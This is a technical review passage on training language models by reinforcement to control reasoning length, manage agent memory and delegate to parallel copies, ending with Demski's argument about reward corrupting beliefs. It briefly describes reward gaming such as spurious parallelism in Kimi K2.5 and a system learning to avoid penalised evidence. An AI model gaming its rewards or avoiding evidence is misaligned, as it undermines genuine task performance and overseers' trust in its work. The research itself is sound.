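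In other models, reinforcement mostly revives a way of thinking they already had. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3, a family of models that can work with or without thinking. The software switches thinking off by inserting an empty block of thought before the answer. Zhu and colleagues trained three of the models with thinking off, rewarding correct answers. The largest, with 8 billion weights, improved from 17 to 43 percent on 90 AIME problems. Its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common. Before this training, the same model already scored 74 percent with thinking on.

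To test whether the improvement came from this existing ability, Zhu and colleagues scaled up the change that training had made to the weights. Accuracy rose as high as 72 percent. At three times the original change, 51 percent of responses contained the marker that ends thinking, although no thinking block was open. This test was exploratory, since such large changes take the model far outside the range it encountered in training. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers identified a small component of the original model's internal activity that separates thinking from not thinking. Resetting that component in the trained model to its original values removed 75 percent of the improvement.

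Length can also fall. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median response got shorter during training for two models, with 8 and 9 billion weights. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), the responses of a model that answers questions about sound recordings shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO. The paper's reward kept length stable, but without its length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. The change in length sometimes seems to match the task. According to *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), a model that grades other models' responses learned to write much more about reasoning problems, barely more about chat, and slightly less about safety.

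### Overthinking and stopping too early

A model overthinks when it keeps thinking after further thought has stopped improving the answer. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) measures this by splitting a correct chain of thought at the point where it first reaches the answer and treating the rest as inefficient. Plain GRPO does not separate the two parts, because it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

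*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reasoning model with 7 billion weights wrote more than 2,600 tokens of thought when asked how far apart two cars will be two hours after one, travelling at 70 miles per hour, passes the other, travelling at 60. The answer takes one subtraction and one multiplication. The researchers also tested the model with and without thinking on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. On the three easiest levels, the model was about as accurate without thinking as with it, and on the first level it was slightly more accurate without. Up to level 4, thinking raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems.

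On hard problems, stopping too early is the more serious mistake. The same model's accuracy on the AIME falls from 53.5 percent to 24.2 percent when it cannot think first. But rewarding length is not a good remedy. When *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) did so, responses became much longer but accuracy hardly changed. Rewarding brevity risks making the model stop too early, so *Walk Before You Run!* does it on a question only when all the model's sampled responses to that question are correct.

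### A reward for useful thought

De Sabbata and colleagues based their reward on the value of computation. It compares the probability that the model gives to the correct answer with and without the chain of thought:

reward = log P(answer | question, thought) − log P(answer | question) − γ × length

If a chain of thought raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the first two terms come to log 4, or about 1.39. With a compute penalty γ of 0.01 per token, the chain would be worthwhile up to about 139 tokens. De Sabbata and colleagues set γ at 0.1, so ten extra tokens are worthwhile only if they multiply the probability by at least about 2.7.

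The training program samples four chains of thought for each question and keeps those with above-average rewards. It then trains a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them, and repeats the process five times. The answer's probability without any thought is the same for all four chains, so it cancels out when the program compares each chain with their average. The program therefore compares thoughts with one another, and tests whether thinking was worthwhile at all only if one of the four is empty or nearly so. It also measures the benefit afterwards, using the known answer, whereas the value of computation is the benefit expected beforehand, so training over many questions has to turn these measurements into an estimate of that expectation.

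The base models were two versions of Llama, with 3 and 8 billion weights. The tests covered school science, common sense, arithmetic word problems and logical deduction. The closest competing method was STaR, which trains on chains of thought that lead to correct answers, regardless of length. The table gives rescaled accuracy, averaged over the four test sets, and the average number of output tokens.

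| Method | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 33.5% (0 tokens) | 45.8% (0 tokens) |
| Prompting the model to reason | 34.8% (262) | 56.4% (254) |
| STaR | 47.4% (223) | 61.9% (215) |
| Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% (171) | 63.5% (146) |

Models trained with the new reward used 23 and 32 percent fewer tokens than under STaR, with differences in accuracy within the margins of error. To check whether the models were simply thinking less about everything, De Sabbata and colleagues divided the questions into easy ones, which the original model could answer at once, and hard ones. The smaller model used 50 percent fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34 percent fewer under STaR. In the larger model, the figure was 36 percent under both methods, so the reward shortened its reasoning without making it more selective. The baselines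 do not include a fixed limit on tokens, which would have been the natural way to test whether the larger model had gained anything from learning its own lengths.

### Training a model to keep to a budget

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a mathematical reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, to think for as long as the user specifies. Each training question ended with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for every token above or below the target. A correct answer that missed the target by 1,000 tokens therefore scored 0.7. It would have had to miss by more than 3,333 tokens to score lower than a wrong answer of exactly the target length.

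A second version, L1-Max, treats the budget as an upper limit. A correct answer that uses the whole budget earns a reward of 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a longer one earns less. Wrong answers earn nothing. The user still sets the budget, but the model learns how much of it to use, which the first version has little freedom to do.

The fixed-budget baseline was S1, which cuts off the chain of thought when the budget runs out, or inserts the word "Wait" if the model is about to stop early. On four sets of mathematics problems, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1 at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens. This comparison favours L1, because L1 was trained with short budgets, whereas S1 interrupted a model trained to use up to 24,000 tokens. A fairer baseline is the same starting model after further training with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens and no length instructions. The exact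 version of L1 scored about one point lower than this model, and L1-Max matched it, often with far fewer tokens than the exact version and in some cases half as many. Learned control therefore gave users an adjustable budget with almost no loss of accuracy, but it did not raise the model's maximum accuracy.

On mathematics problems, the average response length was within about 3 percent of the target, partly because responses that were too long cancelled out those that were too short. The typical error for a single response (root mean square) was 18 percent, and longer training reduced it to 10 percent.

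### Choosing whether to think at all

AdaptThink lets the model choose between thinking and answering at once. Zhang and colleagues wanted the model to skip thinking as often as possible without becoming less accurate, so they rewarded correctness and added a bonus, δ, whenever the first token is the marker that ends thinking. Training then favours skipping only if accuracy without thinking, plus δ, is higher than both accuracy with thinking and the original model's accuracy. With their δ of 0.05, a model that solves a kind of problem 90 percent of the time without thinking and 93 percent with it should learn to skip thinking. If the figures are 60 and 80 percent, it should learn to think.

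The original model almost never skips thinking, so from the first step ordinary sampling would provide no examples of skipping to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore made half of the sampled responses begin with the marker and the other half with a word that usually opens a chain of thought, such as "Alright". The update corrects for these artificial proportions. A model trained with plain GRPO, without the forced openings, never learned to skip. Its responses to MATH-500 shortened to about 3,500 tokens as it learned to stay within the length limit, then grew again, while AdaptThink's fell below 2,000.

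The table compares AdaptThink with the two simplest fixed rules, always thinking and never thinking. The base models are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems. The average number of tokens is in brackets.

| Model and test | Always thinking | AdaptThink | Never thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 79.0% (978) | 83.1% (480) | 69.8% (280) |
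| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 80.6% (4,887) | 82.0% (1,782) | 67.2% (658) |
| 1.5 billion, AIME 2024 | 29.4% (12,073) | 31.0% (6,679) | 14.0% (2,190) |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 87.9% (682) | 91.0% (309) | 85.1% (283) |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 90.2% (3,674) | 92.0% (1,875) | 80.6% (697) |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 53.5% (10,306) | 55.6% (8,599) | 24.2% (1,929) |

Averaged over the three tests, the smaller model's responses were 53 percent shorter and the larger model's were 40 percent shorter. The larger model skipped thinking on 99.6 percent of GSM8K problems but only 6.3 percent of AIME problems, which is desirable because AIME problems are much harder.

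The higher accuracy probably comes more from extra training on mathematics than from choosing when to think. A rival method that always thinks and only penalises length raised the smaller model's accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for AdaptThink, though it shortened responses by only 25 percent. When Zhang and colleagues set the bonus δ to zero, the smaller model still skipped thinking on 70 percent of GSM8K problems, and its average accuracy rose by 5.5 points. At a δ of 0.1, responses were 64.5 percent shorter than the original model's, but accuracy was half a point lower. Raising the bonus therefore saves tokens but lowers accuracy.

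Zhu and colleagues show that thinking can return in a mode meant to exclude it, so AdaptThink's direct answers might also contain some. The share of direct answers containing words such as "wait" rose from 0.9 to 4.2 percent in the larger model and fell slightly in the smaller one. The problem was evidently minor, perhaps because the model could choose to think whenever that helped.

### Thinkless and the single control token

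In *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025), the model starts every response with a control token, either "think" or "short", and writes the rest in that style. The base model is the same 1.5-billion-weight model that Zhang and colleagues used. Before reinforcement, Fang and colleagues trained it on pairs of responses to the same questions, a long one from the full DeepSeek-R1 and a short one from a small mathematics model. This taught it what each control token means and made the two about equally likely, so that both would be sampled often when reinforcement began.

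A correct short response then earns a reward of 1, a correct long response earns 1 − γ, and a wrong response of either kind earns −1. The deduction γ is the same for every correct long response, whatever its length. Suppose γ is 0.2. If the model solves a fraction s of some kind of problem with short responses and a fraction t with long ones, the average rewards are 2s − 1 and 1.8t − 1, so short responses are better when s is more than 0.9t. For example, if the model solves 80 percent of these problems with long responses, it should use short ones if they solve more than 72 percent.

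The choice of mode is hard to train because it depends on a single control token. GRPO averages the loss over all the tokens in a response, so the control token has 1/501 of the weight in a short response with 500 further tokens, and 1/10,001 in a long response with 10,000. The signal about which mode to use is tiny compared with the signal about what to write, and about 20 times weaker for "think" than for "short". Fang and colleagues argue that the short responses therefore dominate the updates.

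The imbalance doesn't reverse what the model learns from a single question, because a failed short response also pushes it towards thinking, and with the larger weight. But if a model has almost stopped thinking by mistake, the imbalance makes that much harder to undo, because the model can learn to resume mainly from its few long responses, whose control tokens have little weight. With the lengths above and the same difference in reward, the average update is about 17 times smaller for a model that thinks on 1 percent of questions than for one that thinks on 99 percent.

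Fang and colleagues solve this with decoupled GRPO, which calculates two losses. One averages over the response tokens alone. The other covers only the control token and has a constant weight of 1/1,000, however long the response is. In the example, this makes the signal for "think" ten times stronger and halves the signal for "short", so the two count equally.

The researchers tested the change by training the same model with plain GRPO. Within 120 updates, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses in each batch used long thinking, and the model had stopped distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. With separate losses, long thinking first became more common because long responses were more accurate at the start. It then declined as short responses improved and the model learned which questions it could answer briefly.

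The weight on the control token also has to suit how quickly the responses improve. When Fang and colleagues raised it from 0.001 to 0.5, the model settled on a mode much sooner. They warn that the model can then permanently assign a question to the long mode because the short mode fails at first, even though a little more training would have made a short response sufficient. Routers in mixture-of-experts models have a similar problem.

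The next table compares Thinkless with three fixed rules. One always has the model think, one sends each question at random to the reasoning model or the small mathematics model, and one always uses the mathematics model. Minerva Algebra is another set of mathematics problems.

| Test | Always thinking | Thinkless | Share thinking | Random choice | Always short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% (18,063) | 27.3% (7,099) | 100% | 14.7% (8,093) | 11.3% (1,128) |
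| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% (3,029) | 94.6% (1,144) | 26% | 92.1% (1,736) | 91.8% (586) |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% (5,675) | 81.8% (2,555) | 52% | 76.1% (3,096) | 76.0% (721) |
| GSM8K | 83.5% (1,919) | 84.2% (624) | 13% | 82.1% (1,086) | 85.7% (447) |

Thinkless scores higher than the random rule on every test and uses fewer tokens. On MATH-500 it gives long responses about as often as the random rule, so its advantage of nearly six points comes from better choices, better responses, or both. But it scores more than four points lower on that test than a model that always thinks. More than half of that loss occurred before reinforcement, since long responses were 83 to 84 percent correct after the warm-up alone.

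Choosing whether to think does not account for all of the reduction in computation. On the AIME, Thinkless used its thinking mode on every problem, so the 61 percent reduction came entirely from shorter chains of thought. On GSM8K, never thinking was the most accurate option and used the least computation, so that fixed rule would be best for someone who only had questions like those.

Later methods still have to prevent the same collapse. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports that its model quickly stopped thinking on all questions, however complex, until the mode token and the response tokens received separate training signals. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) also uses a control token, and adjusts the gradients to account for the extreme differences in length between the two modes.

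### Does learned stopping transfer to new problems?

Zhang and colleagues trained two models with AdaptThink only on mathematics, then tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 35.7 to 42.2 percent while its average response shortened from 1,724 tokens to 1,055. The larger model's accuracy hardly changed, at 63.6 percent, while its average response shortened from 1,257 tokens to 856. Both models skipped thinking on only 16 percent of questions. If those questions were average, skipping could have saved at most 16 percent of the tokens, but the models saved 39 and 32 percent. Most of what transferred from mathematics was therefore probably a habit of thinking more briefly. Skipping so rarely was reasonable, since never thinking would have lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points.

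De Sabbata and colleagues used a harder version of the same test. Their smaller model used 36 percent fewer tokens than STaR and scored 29.5 percent, compared with 27.0 for STaR. The larger one used 28 percent fewer tokens but scored 36.4 percent, compared with 40.2 for STaR. That may be a real loss, although the margins of error just overlap. The smaller model shortened its reasoning less in physics and engineering than in subjects that rely on recalling facts, so some of its ability to adapt the length of its reasoning also carried over.

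Control over exact length transferred less well. Outside mathematics, L1 missed its length targets by 20 to 40 percent on average, mostly because it fell short of large targets on questions that needed little reasoning. Longer training on mathematics reduced the length error on general reasoning from 21 to 11 percent. Fang and colleagues tested Thinkless only on mathematics.

These tests covered a different subject, but each question still had a single checkable answer. De Sabbata and colleagues note that they have not yet tested their method on tasks in which a model acts in a digital environment, where the penalty for computation would also have to cover tool use.

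### Who sets the length in released models?

Developers offer several controls over thinking, and ones that look similar can work differently. An effort setting might select a prompt, cut thinking off at a limit, or give an instruction that the model has learned to follow. Only the last depends on training the model to control how long it thinks.

The clearest documented case of such training is HyperCLOVA X THINK, from the Korean company Naver. Its developers adopted L1's two rewards, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). They added an instruction to think for at most a set number of tokens, using one of five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384. They trained the model with the exact-length reward for about 300 steps and the maximum-length reward for about 100. The user sets the limit, and reinforcement taught the model to stay within it and to stop sooner when possible.

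DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no length target, so the typical length of its reasoning is a by-product of training on answers and of the maximum length its designers set. In a later stage of training the full DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for helpfulness based only on the final summary, not the chain of thought. To keep the reward model from giving longer responses higher scores, DeepSeek trained it on preferred and rejected responses of comparable length.

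Other models learn in training to work in different ways, but the user or the software chooses which one to use. Zhu and colleagues describe how an empty thinking block switches off thinking in Qwen3. Fang and colleagues cite Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron as a model that responds to a "reasoning on/off" prompt. De Sabbata and colleagues include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models whose users control the length of reasoning.

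Routing moves the choice to a separate program, which sends easy questions to a model that uses little compute and hard ones to a model that uses more. The router can follow a fixed rule or be trained, as in RouteLLM, which uses preference data. Fang and colleagues tested a router in which a language model with 7 billion weights rated the difficulty of each question. On GSM8K it scored 85.9 percent with 563 tokens, slightly better than Thinkless on both measures. But on AIME it sent only 47 percent of problems to the reasoning model and scored 16.7 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for Thinkless. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the router having no information about what the other models can do. A large model may rate a problem as easy even though a small model can't solve it without reasoning.

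## How do language-model agents learn what to keep in memory and what to delegate?

In this section, an agent is a language model that works through a long task with tools such as a search engine. Like a model answering a single question, it must decide how long to think, but it must also decide what to keep in memory from one step to the next. Most agents use fixed rules for this. Since 2025, several research groups have used rewards to train agents to decide what to keep and whether to hand part of the work to other copies of the model. The trained agents generally do better than untrained ones, but imitation or a simple fixed rule has often produced most of the improvement.

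### The context window and its usual rules

A language model can use only what is in its context window, the text it takes as input at each step. For an agent, this includes the task, its own reasoning and everything its tools have returned. Enlarging the window only partly solves this problem. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, and that models struggle to use relevant information in very long contexts. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Qwen2.5 designed for a million tokens. It answered 60 percent of questions correctly when the text was 7,000 tokens long, 38 percent at 224,000 tokens and none at 896,000.

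Designers need some way to decide what stays in the context window. The simplest rule drops the oldest text, which may include the original instructions. A more drastic version discards the entire history whenever the window fills. Another common rule has the model write a summary when the text reaches a set length. This preserves the main points, but the text can reach that length halfway through a subtask, before it is clear which details the model will need.

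A third kind of rule stores everything externally and retrieves the passages most similar to the current question. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Memory-R1* that such a search may return too little, or so much that irrelevant passages distract the model. Similarity is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. A note that someone is allergic to nuts matters when choosing a restaurant, even though the two subjects share few words.

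### A precedent from neuroscience

In 2006, the neuroscientists Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank published a model of how the brain could learn what to hold in working memory, the small store people use to keep a phone number in mind. In their model, the prefrontal cortex holds the information, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, work as gates. Dopamine trains these gates to either admit new information or protect what is already there.

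One test task presents a stream of digits and letters. The target is an A followed by an X if the last digit was 1, and a B followed by a Y if it was 2, so the model has to keep the digit in memory while it processes the letters. At first the gates open at random. When the model happens to keep a digit and later earns a reward, it learns that holding the digit predicts reward. From then on, storing a digit immediately triggers a dopamine signal, which reinforces the gate's action before the outcome arrives. A critic in reinforcement learning handles delayed rewards in much the same way.

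Language models can express memory decisions as text or tool calls, so designers can train these decisions with the same methods as any other output. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a progression from hand-written memory rules to systems that learn some memory operations by reinforcement learning, and then to systems that learn the whole process. Many of these systems use GRPO or a close relative. These methods have no critic, so designers have had to find other ways to assign credit to early decisions.

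### Rewriting a memory of fixed length

MemAgent reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, the model replaces its memory with a new one of up to 1,024 tokens. Anything it leaves out is lost, so storing, summarising and deleting are a single action. At the end, the model answers the question from its memory alone. *MEM1* (2025) uses a similar loop for web searches, in which the model is prompted to update a cumulative summary at every step.

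The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training uses a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the spread of the rewards. If one of four readings of a document succeeds, it gets an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25. Every token in a reading's memory updates receives that reading's advantage. A 60,000-token training document requires 12 updates, and the update that saved the crucial fact gets the same credit as the 11 that only copied it. As with any basic policy gradient, training can distinguish the useful updates only over many readings.

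The smaller of two trained models, with 7 billion weights, answered 81 percent of questions correctly on texts of 7,000 tokens and 72 percent on texts of 3.5 million tokens, where it had to rewrite its memory about 700 times. Its base model, which read the whole text at once, answered 52 percent correctly at 7,000 tokens and less than 2 percent at 896,000.

Much of that contrast comes from reading in chunks, which is a fixed procedure. When Yu and colleagues tested the procedure without reinforcement learning, it did better than reading everything at once, but accuracy still fell substantially as documents grew longer. On a second set of questions about shorter and denser texts, the untrained version helped little and sometimes did harm, while the trained 7-billion-weight model averaged 48 percent, compared with 35 percent for the original model. The training evidently mattered, but it taught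 the model to answer questions as well as to manage memory.

To test whether early facts survive repeated rewriting of the memory, the researchers placed half of the evidence at the start of a document and half at the end. At 448,000 tokens, the early evidence had to survive about 90 updates. At every length tested, the smaller model did at least as well with this arrangement as with evidence placed at random. However, the model is given the question before it reads, so it can select facts that bear on the question, whereas a personal assistant has to choose what to store months before anyone asks.

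### Adding, updating and deleting

Memory-R1 works on this harder problem. Its memory is a list of facts from long conversations. For each new piece of information, a "memory manager" model chooses whether to add it, use it to update an existing entry, delete an entry, or do nothing. When a question arrives, a fixed similarity search retrieves 60 entries. A second model, the "answer agent", learns to pick out the relevant ones before it replies.

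Yan and colleagues train the manager by rewarding operations that lead to a correct answer. Each training example starts with a partly built memory and a piece of conversation known to matter for a later question. The manager proposes an operation, the program applies it, and the answer agent, whose weights stay frozen, answers the question. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the expected one. The manager therefore gets immediate feedback on decisions that might matter hundreds of turns later. Because the answer agent doesn't change, a better answer is likely to reflect a better memory. This method requires someone to know in advance which parts of the conversation the questions depend on.

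The researchers trained the system on 152 questions and tested it on 1,307. A separate language model scored the answers, and the table gives the scores for two base models.

| Method | Llama, 8 billion weights | Qwen, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity retrieval from raw conversation | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| Mem0 (same four operations, chosen by an untrained model) | 45.7 | 53.3 |
| Memory-R1's design, trained to imitate GPT-5 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
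| Memory-R1, trained with PPO | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| Memory-R1, trained with GRPO | 62.7 | 61.5 |

The best version of Memory-R1 beats Mem0 by 17 points with Llama and 8 points with Qwen. But imitating GPT-5, a much stronger model, achieves about three quarters of that gain with Llama and nearly all of it with Qwen, and slightly outperforms PPO with both. Reinforcement learning is more attractive when no stronger model is available to imitate, since it needs only questions and answers. The scores also include the effect of training the answer agent, so they overstate what better storage alone would achieve.

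### Folding away finished work

In context folding, the agent compresses its own history when it considers a subtask finished, rather than when the history reaches a certain length. It does this with two special actions. "Branch" opens a separate workspace for a subtask, such as checking when an album came out. "Return" closes the workspace and sends a short message back to the main thread, and the software then removes all the intermediate steps from the context. In one example from Sun and colleagues, four branches reduced 107,000 tokens of searching to 6,000.

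Agents rewarded only for the final result learned to do long searches in the main thread, or to carry on with other work in a branch after finishing its subtask. To discourage this, Sun and colleagues penalized particular tokens. When the main thread fills more than half of the context window, its tokens receive a penalty of 1, except in the steps that open a branch. Tokens in a failed tool call also receive a penalty of 1. If a small judge model flags a branch as having strayed from its subtask, the tokens in that branch receive a penalty of 0.2.

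The program subtracts the penalty from the final reward, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and compares it with the group's average reward. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so ordinary tokens in a successful attempt get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1. Tokens in a branch that strayed get 0.6, and tokens in an overfull main thread get −1, as if the attempt had failed. The penalties change nothing in a failed attempt, because the reward is already 0. The agent therefore learns from them which ways of succeeding to prefer, and they apply to the responsible decisions much more directly than the final reward does.

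They do not check whether the returned message kept the right facts. As in MemAgent, training assigns credit or blame for the final result to the message and everything else the agent wrote.

The table compares agents built on the same 36-billion-weight model and trained by reinforcement learning on the same data. BrowseComp-Plus requires long searches for obscure facts, and SWE-bench Verified requires repairing software.

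| Method | Window in tokens | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 32,000 | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Keep everything | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summarise when full | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Fold, final reward only | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Fold, with penalties | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The fairest comparison between learned folding and the fixed summary rule trains both agents on the final reward alone. Folding then leads by 4.0 points on the first test, only six of 150 questions, and by 1.4 points on the second. The penalties widen the lead to 9.3 and 3.0 points, but the summarising agent had no comparable guidance. Learned folding therefore looks somewhat better than summarising at a set length, though not clearly so on software tasks. The stronger result is that an agent with a small window matched or beat one with a window ten times larger.

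The penalties had a larger effect on behaviour. On BrowseComp-Plus, training on the final reward alone raised accuracy, but it lengthened the main thread from about 12,000 tokens to 22,000 and reduced the share of tasks finished within the limit from 81 to 74 percent. With the penalties, the main thread shrank to under 8,000 tokens and the agent finished 94 percent of tasks. Folding saves space in the context window but does not necessarily reduce computation. On the hardest questions, the agent's total output grew during training from about 100,000 tokens to more than 160,000.

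Summaries raise a further training problem because they determine what the model reads at every later step. As the model learns to summarise differently, the inputs to all its other decisions change. To address this, *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calculates separate losses for the summary and for other actions, much as Fang and colleagues did for the token that chooses whether to think. It also adds a loss that encourages the model to behave consistently with compressed and full context.

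### Splitting work among parallel copies

A folding agent delegates subtasks to itself one at a time, while other systems let several copies work at once. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to split work among copies of itself in Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, 1, 4, 6 and 8 make 10 as (8 − 6) × (4 + 1).

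The model has two control outputs besides ordinary text. "Spawn" starts several helpers and gives each its own instructions, and "join" ends a helper's work and returns a message. Helpers return only successful solutions, which keeps failed attempts out of the main thread. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) adopts the same two actions and contrasts them with majority voting, in which complete attempts run separately and are combined only at the end.

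An untrained model has never seen these actions, so Pan and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate 500,000 examples from a conventional search program. They then trained the main thread and the helpers together with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward for correct solutions. Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 83.4 percent, and the average number of helpers from 6.1 to 8.2. A model trained to search in a single thread reached 60.0 percent after the same kind of reinforcement learning.

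When the researchers instructed the model to use ten helpers, the maximum, on every puzzle, it scored 83.2 percent before reinforcement learning and 83.3 percent after. Always using ten helpers would have produced almost the whole gain from reinforcement learning. This is unsurprising, because the reward did not penalize compute use and so gave the model no incentive to be selective. The trained model did reach the same accuracy with slightly fewer helpers, but the experiment gives little evidence that it learned which puzzles needed them.

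### Training a coordinator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, applies delegation to a large general-purpose model. A coordinator can create helpers, give them subtasks and run them in parallel. Reinforcement learning trains only the coordinator, and the helpers are frozen copies from an earlier stage of training. If both were trained together, a wrong final answer could mean that the coordinator divided the task badly or that a helper made a mistake, and training might correct the wrong one. With the helpers frozen, their output is part of the coordinator's environment, like results from a search engine. However, the helpers cannot learn to work better with the coordinator.

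Early in training, a coordinator may do all the work itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". This is a form of starvation. Suppose the model succeeds on 50 percent of tasks alone but on only 40 percent when it delegates, because it divides the work badly at first. Policy gradient training then makes delegation rarer, and the model may never practise it enough to find divisions that would succeed 60 percent of the time.

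Moonshot's reward therefore has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × helpers created + λ₂ × subtasks finished + task result

The first part rewards the coordinator for creating helpers. If it added 0.15 in the example, the average reward would be 0.55 for delegation and 0.50 for working alone, so the model would keep practising delegation. But a coordinator can also get this reward by creating many helpers with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The second part counters this by rewarding subtasks that helpers complete. A coordinator could presumably still increase its reward by assigning trivial subtasks, so it matters that Moonshot gradually reduces both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, leaving a reward based only on the task result by the end of training.

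Moonshot also limits the time a task may take, measured in "critical steps". The count for each stage is the coordinator's steps plus those of the slowest helper. If the coordinator uses one step to create three helpers that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31. Dividing the longest job equally between two helpers lowers the count to 16. Ten more helpers taking five steps each would add 50 steps of computation without changing the count. The limit therefore encourages balanced divisions of work but does not restrict the total amount of computation.

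On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the coordinated group scored 79.0 percent, compared with 72.7 percent for the same model working alone, and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, a harder search test, the group scored 78.4 percent and the single model 60.6 percent. However, a single agent that discarded its history whenever its context window filled up scored 74.9 percent, so that fixed rule accounts for about four fifths of the 17.8-point gain. The comparisons also don't include an untrained coordinator with the same helpers, which would show how much the learned policy contributed.

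According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), K2.5 was the only industrial system it covered whose developer had disclosed training the coordinator by reinforcement. K2.5 was limited to 100 helpers, and its successor, K2.6, raised the limit to 300. More helpers do not guarantee a proportionate gain in speed. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tested several models as coordinators, K2.5 kept the most helpers running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer.

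### What can a learner infer from one lost fact?

Yan and colleagues give an example of a memory error. A man named Andrew says in one conversation that he has adopted a dog named Buddy, and in a later one that he has adopted another dog, named Scout. An untrained memory manager treats the second statement as a contradiction, so it deletes Buddy and adds Scout. Suppose this happens at step 60, and at step 400 someone asks how many dogs Andrew has adopted. The agent answers "one" instead of "two" and receives a reward of 0.

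The learner cannot tell from the reward alone what went wrong. The manager might never have stored Buddy, the similarity search might have missed the entry, or the answer agent might have ignored it. With an exact-match reward, even a correct answer in different words could score 0. If training applies the reward equally to every decision, as in MemAgent, the sensible decision to store Scout receives the same negative update as the deletion of Buddy.

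Other attempts at the same conversation provide better evidence. If one of four attempts combines the dogs into a single entry and answers correctly, its operations get an advantage of 0.75 and those in the other three get −0.25. But the attempts may differ in dozens of unrelated ways, so it takes many comparisons to identify the deletion as the mistake. If all four attempts delete Buddy, their scores and advantages are all 0, and the learner gets no information about combining the dogs into one entry.

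A replay isolates the cause much more efficiently. The training program can restore the memory as it was at step 60, try the deletion and the combined entry in turn, and ask the same question after each. Since nothing else changes, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the operation. Memory-R1 trains its manager in a similar way. Even then, the reward shows only that the fact mattered for this question. If the question had been the name of Andrew's newest dog, deleting Buddy would have received full reward. The value the system learns for keeping such facts therefore depends on how many of the training questions are about them.

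After training, an agent usually has no correct answer to compare with its own and no saved copy of its earlier memory. The agent's remaining memory entries mention one dog, so the answer "one" agrees with everything it can still look up. Unless someone corrects it or the software keeps a log of deletions, the agent cannot discover that it made a mistake at step 60.

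## Can control over attention corrupt what a system believes?

The memory manager deleted Andrew's first dog by mistake. But reward can also teach a system to avoid evidence, if that evidence tends to bring a penalty. Such a system would still learn correctly from everything it looked at, and its beliefs would go wrong only because it had stopped looking. In theory this can happen easily. People seem to do something similar when they leave a tax letter unopened, although the experimental evidence is mixed. Nobody appears to have demonstrated the whole effect in an artificial system.

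### Demski's dilemma

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues that beliefs need protection from goals but that complete protection is impractical. He describes this part of the essay as intuitive and conjectural. The argument has four steps:

1. A system can learn to predict without reference to its goals, because the data show which way to correct a forecast whatever anyone would like to be true. Learning to act has no such guide (the gradient gap), so it relies on predictions to assign credit.
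2. Practical needs must still influence prediction. A system with limited processing power has to predict the things that matter and control how much computation it spends on them.
3. Any such influence opens a route for corruption. Just as parasitic rules could profit from the bucket brigade, a belief might survive because it attracts reward and not because it is accurate.
4. Sealing off the beliefs would close the route, but it would also block the influence that the system needs.

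Demski also finds a sealed-off layer hard to reconcile with the idea of a unified agent. He argues that if one part of a system maximises reward and another maximises accuracy, the system contains two agents with different aims. An agent that "breaks free" of this arrangement would destroy the structure that made it an agent. He adds that the arrangement looks natural to anyone who never expected the system to be fully unified.

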